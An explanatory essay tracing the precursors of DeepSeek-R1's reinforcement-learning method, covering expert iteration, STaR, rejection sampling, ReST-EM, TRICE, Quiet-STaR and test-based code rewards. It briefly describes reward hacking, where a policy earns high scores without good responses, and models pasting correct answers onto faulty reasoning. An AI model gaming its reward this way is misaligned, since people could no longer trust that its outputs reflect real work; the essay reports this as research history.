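# The origins of DeepSeek-R1's training method: earlier and parallel work on rewarding checked answers

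## The question and the terms needed to answer it

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Anyone could download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Before it answers a question, it writes out its reasoning, sometimes for thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it may check a step or drop an approach and try another. DeepSeek got this behavior mainly through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and the reward depended mostly on whether the final answer passed a check. In mathematics and programming, the model roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which had introduced this style of long reasoning four months earlier.

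How much of this was DeepSeek's own idea is disputed. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company claims the first open research to show that reinforcement learning alone, with no example solutions to imitate, can bring out reasoning in a language model. It bases this claim on a sibling model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, called R1 "much less interesting from an innovation or engineering perspective than V3", the earlier DeepSeek model on which R1 builds. The remark, which Willison quoted on his weblog, comes from *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay in which Amodei mainly argued for limits on chip sales to China. According to notes on the essay, *Dario Amodei — On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, his reason was that R1 essentially replicated what OpenAI had done with o1.

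A competitor has some motive to say that. But Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also writes that the training setup was not entirely new, and that the bigger change was how much of the training went to it. Lambert has a stake too, having co-authored one of the precursors. On the other side, a reader commenting in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* quotes the team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark, who thought R1-Zero significantly more important than R1. The reader wondered whether R1-Zero had already been obvious to the big laboratories or whether Amodei was playing it down.

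These people are partly talking about different things. Amodei compares R1 with o1, whose training OpenAI had not published in any detail. DeepSeek claims a first for R1-Zero in *open* research, so both could be right. To get further, we need to divide the method into smaller ideas and define some terms for them.

### From predicting text to solving a problem

Lambert illustrates the training with a small arithmetic question: what is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20? The answer is 77.

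A **base model** is a language model that has so far been trained only to predict text, so it continues whatever text it is given. When Lambert gave the base model Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Given the question about primes, a base model might produce 77 or four more quiz questions, since either can follow a question on a web page.

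A **chain of thought** is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Here the model would list the eight primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19), add them one at a time and arrive at 77. It generates these steps like any other text, and they become part of the input it uses to predict each later word. DeepSeek credits Wei and colleagues with showing in 2022 that prompting a model to write such steps improves its results in arithmetic and other reasoning tasks.

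**Supervised fine-tuning** continues the prediction training on chosen examples, each a question with a good response. If the worked solution above is one of them, training makes that solution more probable, token by token. This reliably teaches a format, but a person or another model has to supply the solutions, and the model being trained learns to imitate those particular ones. DeepSeek worried that human examples would limit a model to human ways of solving problems.

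In **reinforcement learning**, the model writes its own responses, each response receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This requires no example solutions. Researchers call the model in this setting the **policy**, meaning a rule that assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a question x.

Suppose the policy generates eight responses to the primes question. Two end in 77 and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0, so the average reward is 0.25. A policy-gradient method, the usual kind of algorithm here, can weight each response by the difference between its reward and that average: +0.75 for the two correct responses and −0.25 for the six wrong ones. It then adjusts the network's parameters to make the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely, without showing the model how to add primes.

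If all eight responses had been wrong, or all eight correct, every distance would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. This training can therefore only start from a model that already succeeds some of the time, so an idea could be sound in 2022 and still do little until base models improved. Lambert reports that several sources say reinforcement learning for reasoning became workable in about 2024, with the leading models of that time.

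### Where the reward comes from

Before R1, the best-known use of reinforcement learning on language models was reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI described the method for InstructGPT in 2022 and then used it, with small changes, for ChatGPT. Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* divides it into three steps. First, people write good responses to a set of prompts, and the base model learns to imitate them. Second, the resulting model produces several responses to each prompt, people rank these, and another network, the **reward model**, learns to predict the rankings. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single score instead of a next word. Third, reinforcement learning trains the policy, which is the model from the first step, to write responses that the reward model scores highly.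 For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

Learning the score makes sense when no formula for quality exists. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost. People can judge which of two explanations is better, based on clarity, accuracy and completeness, even if they can't write down the rule they are using. But the learned score only approximates what people want. With enough training, the policy finds responses that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek said it kept neural reward models out of R1-Zero's training because of reward hacking and because retraining them would take more computing resources and complicate the process.

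The question about primes needs no such judge, because a few lines of code can pull the final number out of the response and compare it with 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. A reward that comes from a fixed check like this, rather than from a learned model, is called a **verifiable reward**. For a program, the check is a set of tests. Lambert's example asks for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers and checks, among other things, that the tenth is 55. Many different programs would pass. Since *Tulu 3* (2024), a project of the Allen Institute for AI, such training has usually been called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) likewise defines it by its use of automatically checkable signals rather than models of human preference.

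In mathematical terms the two methods are close relatives. Both look for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward over the policy's own responses. The second, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model, usually the one it started from, and β sets the weight of that penalty. With human feedback, r is the output of the reward model. The Tülu 3 team kept this objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, so RLVR could use much of the machinery that people had already built for human feedback. When the check gives only 1 or 0, the first term is the probability that the policy gets the answer right, which is 0.25 in the example above.

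A fixed check also has limits. A response could count 9 as a prime, leave out 2 and 7, add 3, 5, 9, 11, 13, 17 and 19 to get 77, and still receive the full reward. This is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. A process reward instead scores each step and would catch the 9, but something has to judge the steps. The check also can't score an answer about opportunity cost, and for open-ended requests of that kind DeepSeek went back to reward models in the last stage of training R1.

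### The works in order of date

The table dates each work by when its first version became public, which for a research paper can be many months before a conference or journal publishes it.

| Date | Work | Idea it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Expert iteration (Anthony, Tian and Barber) | Find good moves in a board game by search, train a network to imitate them, repeat |
| June 2017 | Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences (Christiano and colleagues) | A reward model that learns from human comparisons |
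| July 2017 | Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO (Schulman and colleagues) | A policy-gradient method that limits each update and usually trains a second network to predict reward |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind) | Learning Go from self-play, with no human games to imitate |
| September 2019 | Fine-tuning language models from human preferences (Ziegler and colleagues) | Human feedback applied to language models |
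| October 2021 | Training verifiers to solve math word problems (Cobbe and colleagues) | A learned verifier that picks among sampled solutions |
| January 2022 | Chain-of-thought prompting (Wei and colleagues) | Written reasoning before the answer |
| March 2022 | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | The three-step recipe for human feedback |
| March 2022 | STaR (Zelikman and colleagues) | Fine-tuning a model on its own reasoning where that reasoning led to the right answer |
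| July 2022 | CodeRL (Le and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning with rewards from program tests |
| November 2022 | Process- and outcome-based feedback (Uesato and colleagues) | Rewarding steps compared with rewarding answers |
| May 2023 | Let's Verify Step by Step (Lightman and colleagues) | Human labels for each step of a solution |
| August 2023 | Scaling relationships in mathematical reasoning (Yuan and colleagues) | Fine-tuning on many sampled correct solutions |
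| December 2023 | Math-Shepherd (Wang and colleagues) | Step rewards without human labels |
| February 2024 | DeepSeekMath (Shao and colleagues) | Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which replaces PPO's second network with the average reward of several answers to one question |
| March 2024 | Quiet-STaR (Zelikman and colleagues) | Generating hidden reasoning while predicting text |
| August 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 (Xin and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning with rewards from a proof checker |
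| September 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | Long chains of thought learned by reinforcement learning |
| October 2024 | VinePPO (Kazemnejad and colleagues) | A PPO variant with a right-or-wrong reward for math answers |
| November 2024 | *Tulu 3* | Verifiable rewards as one stage in training a general assistant |
| November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba's Qwen team) | A downloadable model with long reasoning |
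| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | The base model for R1 |
| January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot AI) | Large-scale reinforcement learning with long chains of thought |
| January 2025 | *DeepSeek-R1* | Large-scale reinforcement learning on checked answers, starting in R1-Zero from a base model |

A good part of what R1 drew on was DeepSeek's own earlier work, which appears in several of these rows. DeepSeek's researchers describe both Math-Shepherd and DeepSeekMath as their previous work, and the company also developed the prover and V3.

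### What counts as inherited, parallel or new

An idea counts here as inherited if DeepSeek reuses it or cites an earlier source for it. It counts as parallel if another group reached it independently at about the same time, and as new if no earlier public work had it.

GRPO's origin is easy to trace because DeepSeek names DeepSeekMath as the source, and seven of that paper's nine authors are among R1's core contributors. STaR's influence is harder to establish because the first version of the R1 report, from January 2025, does not cite it. A later version has a related-work section that describes STaR and explains how R1 differs. The added citation shows that DeepSeek sees the two methods as related, but it is weak evidence that anyone had STaR in mind when they designed the training. In such cases, it may be fairest to conclude that the idea was already widely known in the field.

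Missing citations need similar care. Neither version cites VinePPO, Tülu 3 or Kimi k1.5. Kimi k1.5 came out in the same month as R1, so independent work is by far the most likely explanation. Tülu 3 appeared two months before R1, which also suggests parallel work, but less strongly, because two months is long enough to read a paper.

None of the tests fits o1 neatly. DeepSeek cites o1 and measured R1 against it, so it clearly inherited the goal from o1, which had shown that long chains of thought improve results. OpenAI never published the recipe, so DeepSeek could not inherit it in the same way, and it cannot count as earlier public work. "New" here therefore means new in public. The LessWrong reader asked whether somebody at OpenAI or Anthropic had already run the equivalent of R1-Zero, and published papers cannot settle that.

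Whether an idea is new also depends on how broadly it is defined. Lambert points out that updating a model according to whether its answer was correct is almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. If the idea is defined that broadly, nothing in the table is new. The Tülu 3 team said that earlier work, VinePPO, had used such rewards for mathematics, and claimed the extension to a general assistant as their own step. The tests are useful only when the idea is narrow enough to have had a first use, such as starting from a base model with no fine-tuning.

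Finally, "new" can mean several things, and much of the quarrel over R1 comes from mixing them up. A method can be a new idea, as GRPO was in February 2024. It can also be a new combination, which puts existing parts together for the first time. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, a 2026 study that reconstructs how research projects developed, describes R1-Zero in roughly this way, as GRPO applied to the V3 base model with rule-based rewards and a simple output template. Or a method can be new in scale, doing a known thing with far more computation or a stronger starting model. Lambert names scale as one of the main differences between R1 and its precursors. By his figures, the reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, only about 5% of what it took to pretrain V3.

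The fourth is disclosure, which makes public something that others may already have known. Amodei suspected that R1 drew so much attention largely because it showed users its chain of thought, which o1 kept hidden, and he called that a user interface choice. Researchers outside the large laboratories got much more than a visible chain of thought, because they could now read a training recipe and download the resulting model.

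## Retraining a model on its own correct answers

Researchers can use a check on final answers to improve a model even without a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model attempts many questions, and researchers discard the attempts that end in a wrong answer, fine-tune the model on the rest, and repeat the process with the improved model. When DeepSeek trained R1, researchers had been using versions of this loop for about three years with language models, and for longer with board games.

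### Expert iteration, from Hex to formal proofs

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of a board with a chain of stones. The program combined an apprentice and an expert. The apprentice was a neural network that immediately proposed a move for a given position. The expert was a tree search that simulated 10,000 continuations before choosing a move, so it played better but far more slowly.

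In each round, the apprentice played against itself to produce positions, the expert searched those positions for good moves, and a new apprentice learned to imitate the expert's choices. The expert's search then used the new apprentice to decide which moves to examine first, which made the expert stronger in the next round.

This feedback greatly strengthened the search. With an apprentice guiding it, the search won 97% of its games against the same search without one. The guidance halved the search's speed, but doubling the number of unguided simulations instead would have raised the win rate only to 56%. The loop also learned stronger play faster than REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. The final program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion, when both ran the same number of search iterations. DeepMind independently developed the same loop for AlphaGo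 Zero, using roughly 100,000 times as much computation.

Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, applied the loop to a language model at OpenAI. The model had 774 million parameters and wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. In each round, they searched for proofs of about 25,000 statements from Lean's main library, kept the successful ones, and fine-tuned the starting model afresh on the human proofs and all the proofs found so far. Over eight rounds, the share of held-out statements that the model proved in a single attempt rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. By the end, more than 90% of the training data was the model's own output.

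A second experiment separated the effect of retraining from that of trying more often. Polu and colleagues generated 5,600 inequalities of graded difficulty, without proofs, and ran two loops on them, one that retrained the model between rounds and one that only kept sampling. The retrained model eventually proved only six of the 800 statements in the hardest grade, but the sampling loop proved none. Nobody had given the model a proof that hard, so it must have reached that level by learning from easier proofs.

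The method's gains were still limited. On miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, single-attempt success on the test set rose from 25.9% to 29.6%. Polu and colleagues thought the main obstacle was that their models could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps.

### STaR, step by step

A month later, *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to reasoning in ordinary English, where no program can check the steps and only the final answer can be compared with the correct one. The paper names expert iteration as an inspiration and discusses the Lean work as a forerunner.

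STaR needs a pretrained model, a large set of questions with known answers but no worked solutions, and about ten worked examples to put in the prompt. Zelikman and colleagues call the chain of thought a rationale. The loop runs as follows:

1. Put the worked examples in front of each question and let the current model write a rationale and an answer.
2. Compare the answer with the known one. If they match, keep the question, rationale and answer as a training example.
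3. If they don't match, ask again with the correct answer marked in the prompt. Keep the new rationale if it arrives at that answer, but delete the hint from the stored example, as if the model had found the reasoning unaided.
4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on everything kept in this round.
5. Return to step 1 with the resulting model, and stop when accuracy no longer rises.

STaR adds a step called rationalization because the training loop otherwise stalls: a question that the model keeps failing never produces a training example, so the model never gets better at it. In this step, the prompt marks the correct answer, and the model only has to explain why it fits. For example, one prompt asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and marks "grocery cart" as correct among five choices.

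In step 4, Zelikman and colleagues discard the improved network each time to avoid overfitting. Only the data carries over to the next round, and it gets better because a better model generated it.

### Why the filter amounts to a policy gradient

Zelikman and colleagues showed that STaR approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0, although it resembles supervised fine-tuning.

Take one question x, and let y be a whole response, rationale and answer together, with reward R(y). As before, the average reward is the probability of a correct answer:

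J = Σ_y π(y | x) · R(y)

To improve the model, we need the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest. The rewards don't depend on the parameters, so only π changes. Since ∇π = π · ∇log π,

∇J = Σ_y π(y | x) · R(y) · ∇log π(y | x) = E[R(y) · ∇log π(y | x)]

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, so sampling a few of them gives an estimate. R is 0 for a wrong response, so its term vanishes, and 1 for a correct response, so its term is ∇log π(y | x). This is exactly the step that supervised fine-tuning takes when it imitates y. Keeping only the correct responses in step 2 therefore has the same effect as multiplying each response's term by its reward.

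Suppose the model samples four responses to the earlier question about the sum of the primes below 20. They end in 77, 78 (it counted 1 as a prime), 75 (it forgot 2) and 58 (it forgot 19). Only the first is correct, so the estimate is

¼ · (1 · ∇log π(y₁) + 0 + 0 + 0) = ¼ · ∇log π(y₁)

Fine-tuning on the first response alone gives ∇log π(y₁), which has the same direction but four times the length. The learning rate can compensate for this difference. The three wrong responses lose probability only because all probabilities must sum to one. Subtracting the average reward, as in the earlier example with eight responses, would also lower their probabilities directly, and this became important in the math training of 2024.

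STaR used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every position, so it generated one response per question instead of four. If that response ended in 78, the model would immediately be given the hint, even if one of four random attempts would have reached 77.

Zelikman and colleagues list two ways in which STaR approximates the policy gradient. First, it uses greedy decoding, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy but biases which rationales the model explores. Second, it takes many gradient steps on one batch of responses, although the policy gradient formula holds exactly only for the model that produced them. Restarting from the original network takes STaR further from the formula, as do the hints, because rationales written with hints come from a model that has already seen the answer. STaR is therefore only loosely related to the policy gradient, and Zelikman and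 colleagues left a closer study of the link to future work. The approximations let STaR run on ordinary fine-tuning code.

### What STaR gained with GPT-J

Most of the experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, each with five options, and GSM8K has grade-school math word problems that take two to eight steps to solve.

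| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned to give the answer directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

STaR without hints scored almost nine points higher than the model fine-tuned directly on answers, even though it trained on only the 69.7% of CommonsenseQA training questions it had solved, while the other model trained on all of them. The written reasoning therefore probably explains the gain. With hints, STaR nearly matched a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model 30 times larger, which scored 73.0%.

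The GSM8K results are less impressive. The model scored nearly twice as high as with direct fine-tuning, but it still failed nine in ten problems, and hints added usable rationales for only 0.5% of the training questions.

The loop looked strongest on addition. GPT-J started below 1% accuracy on two-digit sums, and after 16 rounds it correctly answered 89.5% of sums with one to five digits. A model trained on the answers without written steps reached 76.3%.

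With the older and smaller GPT-2, which lacked the initial successes that such training needs, the loop failed to start even on addition.

Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling at a higher temperature instead of using hints. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable next token, so raising it gives more varied attempts. Temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 consistently produced worse models than STaR without hints, because the varied attempts more often reached a correct answer through incorrect reasoning, which the model then trained on. On arithmetic problems involving addition, the written steps eventually became meaningless.

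This result did not hold for every model. Later groups sampled at a temperature of 0.7 or higher and their models improved, most likely because they had better base models. R1's training depends on drawing varied answers to the same question, so it would have been difficult if the result had been universal.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

STaR's filter relies on the assumption that reasoning which ends in the right answer is mostly sound. This is fair for addition, where a wrong step almost always gives a wrong sum, but weaker for CommonsenseQA, where random guessing scores 20% and crude word association about 30%. Zelikman and colleagues found many circular rationales on CommonsenseQA: the answer must have a certain property, this choice has it, so this is the answer.

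True-or-false questions are worse still, because a guess passes the filter half the time. Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested STaR on such questions in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*. Their problems give a list of rules, some about invented things ("Every wumpus is feisty"), and ask whether a statement follows. They ran two rounds on LLaMA 13B, an open model from Meta, with 200 problems attempted per round.

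Plain STaR brought no meaningful improvement. Poesia and colleagues then added LogicGuide, which has the model restate the rules in formal logic and uses a theorem prover to restrict it to conclusions that follow logically. Training on all guided solutions with a correct answer raised accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round. Accuracy stayed there because the model sometimes took a few valid steps and then guessed. When the researchers kept only solutions whose final answer had a complete formal derivation, accuracy reached 86%. The two guided versions differed only in which solutions they kept for training, so the six-point gap is a fairly direct measure of the harm done by lucky guesses.

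Training on unsound examples can still help, however. Poesia and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 of its own correct solutions to such puzzles and tested it on ReClor, a set of four-way reading questions from law and business school admission tests. The original model scored 52.5%. Training on uncertified solutions raised its score to 58.3%, and training on LogicGuide solutions raised it to 65%.

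The problem is milder in mathematics, because a number like 77 is hard to guess. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, saw correct answers with wrong reasoning in their training at Google, but found that these didn't stop the model from improving on most tasks. They suggest this was because their base model was better than GPT-J and wrote sound rationales more often from the start.

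Giving the model the correct answer as a hint worked badly by comparison. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (*Beyond Human Data*, 2023) tried hints in preliminary experiments at Google DeepMind and saw a substantial increase in solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning. Phan and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained a separate model to write rationales with the answer in view. It learned to write almost the same reasoning as a model without the answer, including the mistakes, and then to paste in the correct result at the end. Later work in this line mostly dropped hints, even though they gave STaR its best scores, and R1's recipe contains nothing like them.

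### More samples and larger models

Later versions replaced the hint with the thing that had failed for GPT-J, namely many random attempts at each question.

In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) at Alibaba retrained a model on its own correct answers in a single round, which they called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned a model on GSM8K's human-written solutions and had it write 100 solutions to each training question at a temperature of 0.7. They then removed every solution with a wrong answer or an arithmetic mistake, kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, and retrained the pretrained model on the human and generated solutions together. DeepSeek later used a similar filter in one of the middle stages of R1's training.

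Adding a model's own correct solutions to the human ones raised LLaMA 7B's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7% and LLaMA-2 13B's from 50.0% to 54.8%. The largest model, LLaMA 33B, did not improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after). Almost 89 of every 100 attempts it made were correct, but they contained only 2.8 distinct methods per question, against about 5.3 for the 7B model, because it had overfitted the training set.

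Yuan and colleagues concluded that the number of *different* correct solutions is what matters. Keeping all the duplicates gave about the same accuracy but took more computation. Doubling the number of samples helped less each time because new solution methods became harder to find. Pooling solutions from several models worked better and raised LLaMA 7B's accuracy to 49.3%. They still described a better pretrained model as the fundamental solution, which fits the history of R1 rather well.

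Singh and colleagues returned to repeated rounds, using much larger models from Google's PaLM 2 family. They worked on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on introductory programming problems from APPS, where a solution has to pass tests. In each round, they sampled 32 attempts per math problem or 64 per programming problem, and kept at most ten correct ones for each problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate. They then retrained the base model on only those solutions, without any written by humans.

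Their name for the method, ReST-EM, refers to expectation-maximization, a classical statistical procedure for data with a missing part. It alternates between filling in the missing part with the current model and refitting the model to the result. Here the missing part is the worked solution. If π_t is the model at the start of round t, the next one is

π_{t+1} = the π that maximizes E_{y ∼ π_t}[R(y) · log π(y | x)]

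The samples come from π_t, which stays fixed for the whole round, whereas standard reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the model as it changes. Keeping π_t fixed lets a team generate all of a round's data before training on it, which is much simpler with very large models. The drawback is that, as training proceeds, the samples become less representative of what the current model would produce.

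On MATH, ReST-EM added 5.9 points to a smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.3 to the largest, so the gains did not shrink with model size as they had for Yuan and colleagues. Singh and colleagues also compared training on human-written and model-written solutions to the same roughly 5,000 problems, with one solution for each. The model learned more from its own solutions. They suspect this is because those solutions are closer to what it would naturally write. DeepSeek had a different reason for avoiding human examples, as it worried that they would restrict a model to human methods.

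Most of the gain on MATH came in the first round, though repetition still helped slightly. The largest model reached 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third, compared with 40.3% for a single round with three times as many samples. On the programming problems, the second round lowered test scores while training scores kept rising. Singh and colleagues attributed this to overfitting on a small training set of 2,342 problems.

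They also tested STaR's practice of restarting from the original network. Continuing from the latest model gave similar results on APPS but clearly worse ones on HumanEval, another set of programming problems. *AdaSTaR* (2025) lists later methods that restart and others that continue, so neither approach became standard, although policy-gradient training always continues from the latest model.

### Uses for the wrong answers

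All these methods discard failed attempts, and with them most of the computation spent on hard questions. They also give hard questions less weight in training. If p is the probability of answering a question correctly, a method that maximizes average accuracy follows the gradient of p, which equals p times the gradient of log p. A question that the model solves 5% of the time therefore gets a weight of 0.05, and one that it solves 90% of the time gets 0.9. Phan and colleagues argue that this is why STaR tends to stop making progress on difficult questions.

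Their own method, TRICE, maximizes log p instead, which removes that factor. It stores one correct rationale for each question. At every training step the model writes a new rationale, which replaces the stored one if its answer is correct. The model is then trained to imitate the stored rationale, so a hard question keeps contributing to training even when the latest attempt fails.

TRICE also learns from wrong rationales. To reduce noise, it subtracts a term that averages zero, scaled by β, the share of recent attempts that were correct. A new correct rationale then gets a weight of 1 − β, and a new wrong one gets −β while the stored correct rationale keeps its full weight. If one in four recent attempts was correct, the weights on new rationales are +0.75 and −0.25, the same as in a policy gradient that subtracts the average reward.

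Phan and colleagues tested this on a PaLM 2 model, though they trained only a set of vectors placed in front of the prompt, not the network's weights. Across 27 reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection, average accuracy was 62.0% with STaR, 67.8% with TRICE without the correction, and 72.8% with full TRICE. On most of the tasks, the model trained with STaR had memorized its rationales, so each new round reproduced the old ones.

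On GSM8K, by contrast, plain rejection sampling scored highest. It made four attempts per question, discarded the wrong ones, and reached 77.9%, compared with 74.7% for TRICE and 53.5% for STaR. TRICE came close, at 77.7%, only when it started from human-written examples. Phan and colleagues write in their discussion that TRICE outperformed rejection sampling, which is true of their BIG-Bench Hard results but not of their GSM8K results. At the end of 2023, it was still unclear whether learning from wrong answers helped.

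*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used incorrect solutions to help train a second model, a verifier, while still training the solver on correct solutions only. The verifier was trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem, using Direct Preference Optimization, a method that makes the better response in a pair more probable and the worse one less so, without a separate reward model. For a new problem, the solver writes many candidate solutions and the verifier picks one.

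With Meta's LLaMA 2 and Code Llama models, V-STaR improved test accuracy over earlier methods by 6 to 17 points in mathematics and 4 to 12 points in programming. Some of its lead over STaR comes from choosing among 64 candidate answers, while STaR generates only one. But V-STaR also beat a verifier that was built from a single round of samples and chose among the same number of candidates.

The gains levelled off here too. A fourth round added 0.3 points on one of the programming benchmarks, and using more than 16 candidates helped little. More of the progress between rounds came from better verifiers than from better solvers. When Hosseini and colleagues used the verifier to write solutions, its ability to solve problems began to decline after a few updates. The method used wrong answers to improve the verifier but still trained the solver only on its own correct answers.

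### Quiet-STaR and thoughts without questions

Every method so far needs questions with known answers. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, looked for a way around this and used ordinary text as the answer key. After each token of a web page, the model writes several short hidden thoughts and then predicts the words that actually come next. A good thought makes those words easier to predict. The reward for thought j is

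r_j = log p(next words | thought j) − log p̄(next words)

where p̄ is the average over all the thoughts sampled at that position. REINFORCE then makes the better thoughts more probable. Because new thoughts at first only confuse the model, a small extra network learns how much weight to give the prediction made with the thought and how much to the one made without it.

Comparing several samples from the same starting point with their own average is also the central idea of GRPO, which DeepSeek had published a month earlier. This looks like parallel work, and Zelikman and colleagues credit TRICE as a loose inspiration for using several samples. But they left out negative rewards because these made training unstable, so below-average thoughts did not contribute to the gradient, just as wrong answers had not in STaR.

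Quiet-STaR started from the base model Mistral 7B and trained it on math-heavy web pages. Without training on either benchmark, the model improved its accuracy in answering directly from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA. Longer thoughts helped more. Training on general web text gave smaller gains, to 8.1% and 42.6%. Most words in a text are easy to predict, and the benefit was concentrated in the hard ones, such as the name of the theorem a proof is about to use.

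Benchmark scores later declined in several runs. Zelikman and colleagues think the model may have started using the thoughts for other purposes, since nothing in the training tied them to answering questions. The method also took a lot of compute, because the model had to write a whole thought for every token of text. A follow-up, *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025), used a gradual curriculum and then reinforcement learning to return the model to ordinary prediction without thought tokens.

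Quiet-STaR narrows what DeepSeek can claim as new in R1-Zero. Ten months earlier, it applied a policy gradient to a base model's reasoning without showing the model any example rationales. But it combined this with ordinary training on text, and the model's thoughts were typically about a dozen tokens long. It also rewarded thoughts for improving the prediction of web text, without checking whether an answer was correct.

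## Tests and proof checkers as the source of reward

Comparing a final answer with a known one works only when the question has a single short answer. A request for a program or a proof has no such answer, but a computer can still check the result. Polu and colleagues used a proof checker to pick proofs for their model to imitate, and the same check can supply the reward in reinforcement learning.

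For a program, as in the earlier Fibonacci example, the check is a set of tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. A program that passes every test within the time limit earns the full reward, whether it uses a slow loop or a clever formula.

A proof in Lean is typically a series of commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. Lean accepts the proof only if every tactic is valid and nothing remains at the end. This check requires a formal statement of the theorem, but not a known proof to compare against.

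These checks differ in how much they guarantee. A program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. A final answer can be right even when the reasoning is wrong, as in the primes example. A proof that Lean accepts is correct, and the only remaining doubt is whether the formal statement matches the intended problem.

### Rewarding programs that pass their tests

*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a model this way at the software company Salesforce. *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) refined the reward at Tencent, and *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied a simpler reward to much larger models at Meta.

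| Work | Starting model | Reward | Benchmark | Problems solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | CodeT5 (770 million parameters) | +1 if all tests pass, −0.3 if any fails, −0.6 for a crash, −1 if the program does not compile | APPS | 2.00% → 2.20% |
| Liu and colleagues | CodeT5 (770 million) and CodeGen (2.7 billion) | Similar levels, plus a penalty on the faulty line and credit for the share of tests passed | APPS | 1.30% → 1.45% and 1.64% → 2.04% |
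| Gehring and colleagues | Llama 3.1 Instruct (70 billion) | +1 if all tests pass, −1 if any fails, −0.2 for a response without valid code | CodeContests | 27.5% → 40.1%, with up to three attempts |

APPS has 10,000 problems from coding websites. Half are reserved for evaluating models, and these have about 20 test cases each. CodeContests has harder problems from programming competitions.

CodeRL graded failures, which gives a model something to learn from even when it solves only 2% of the problems. Le and colleagues also subtracted the reward of the model's most probable program from the reward of each sampled program. Suppose the most probable program does not compile (−1) and a sampled one runs but fails a test (−0.3). The sampled program then gets −0.3 − (−1) = +0.7, so training makes it more likely even though it is wrong. They also trained a second network, the critic, to predict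 the test outcome and used its predictions to weight each token separately, because a single misplaced space can break an otherwise correct program.

Together, these techniques let CodeRL solve about ten more of the 5,000 test problems. The paper's headline figure of 2.69% is higher because it was measured with a procedure that repairs programs at answer time. When Liu and colleagues re-tested the released CodeRL model with different sampling settings and no repair, it solved 1.30%, no more than their own model trained only by imitation.

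Two other CodeRL results seem to count against the method R1 later used. Without the critic, when every token in a program received the same reward, the model solved 1.62% of the problems. When Le and colleagues kept the critic but stopped training the model to imitate human solutions during the reinforcement learning phase, it solved 1.64%. It had solved 2.00% before that phase. R1's training gives every token of an answer the same credit, and R1-Zero imitates no human solutions. CodeRL's lower scores may have more to do with using a small model that rarely succeeded than with the idea itself, but in 2022 they gave readers good reason to keep both the critic and the human solutions.

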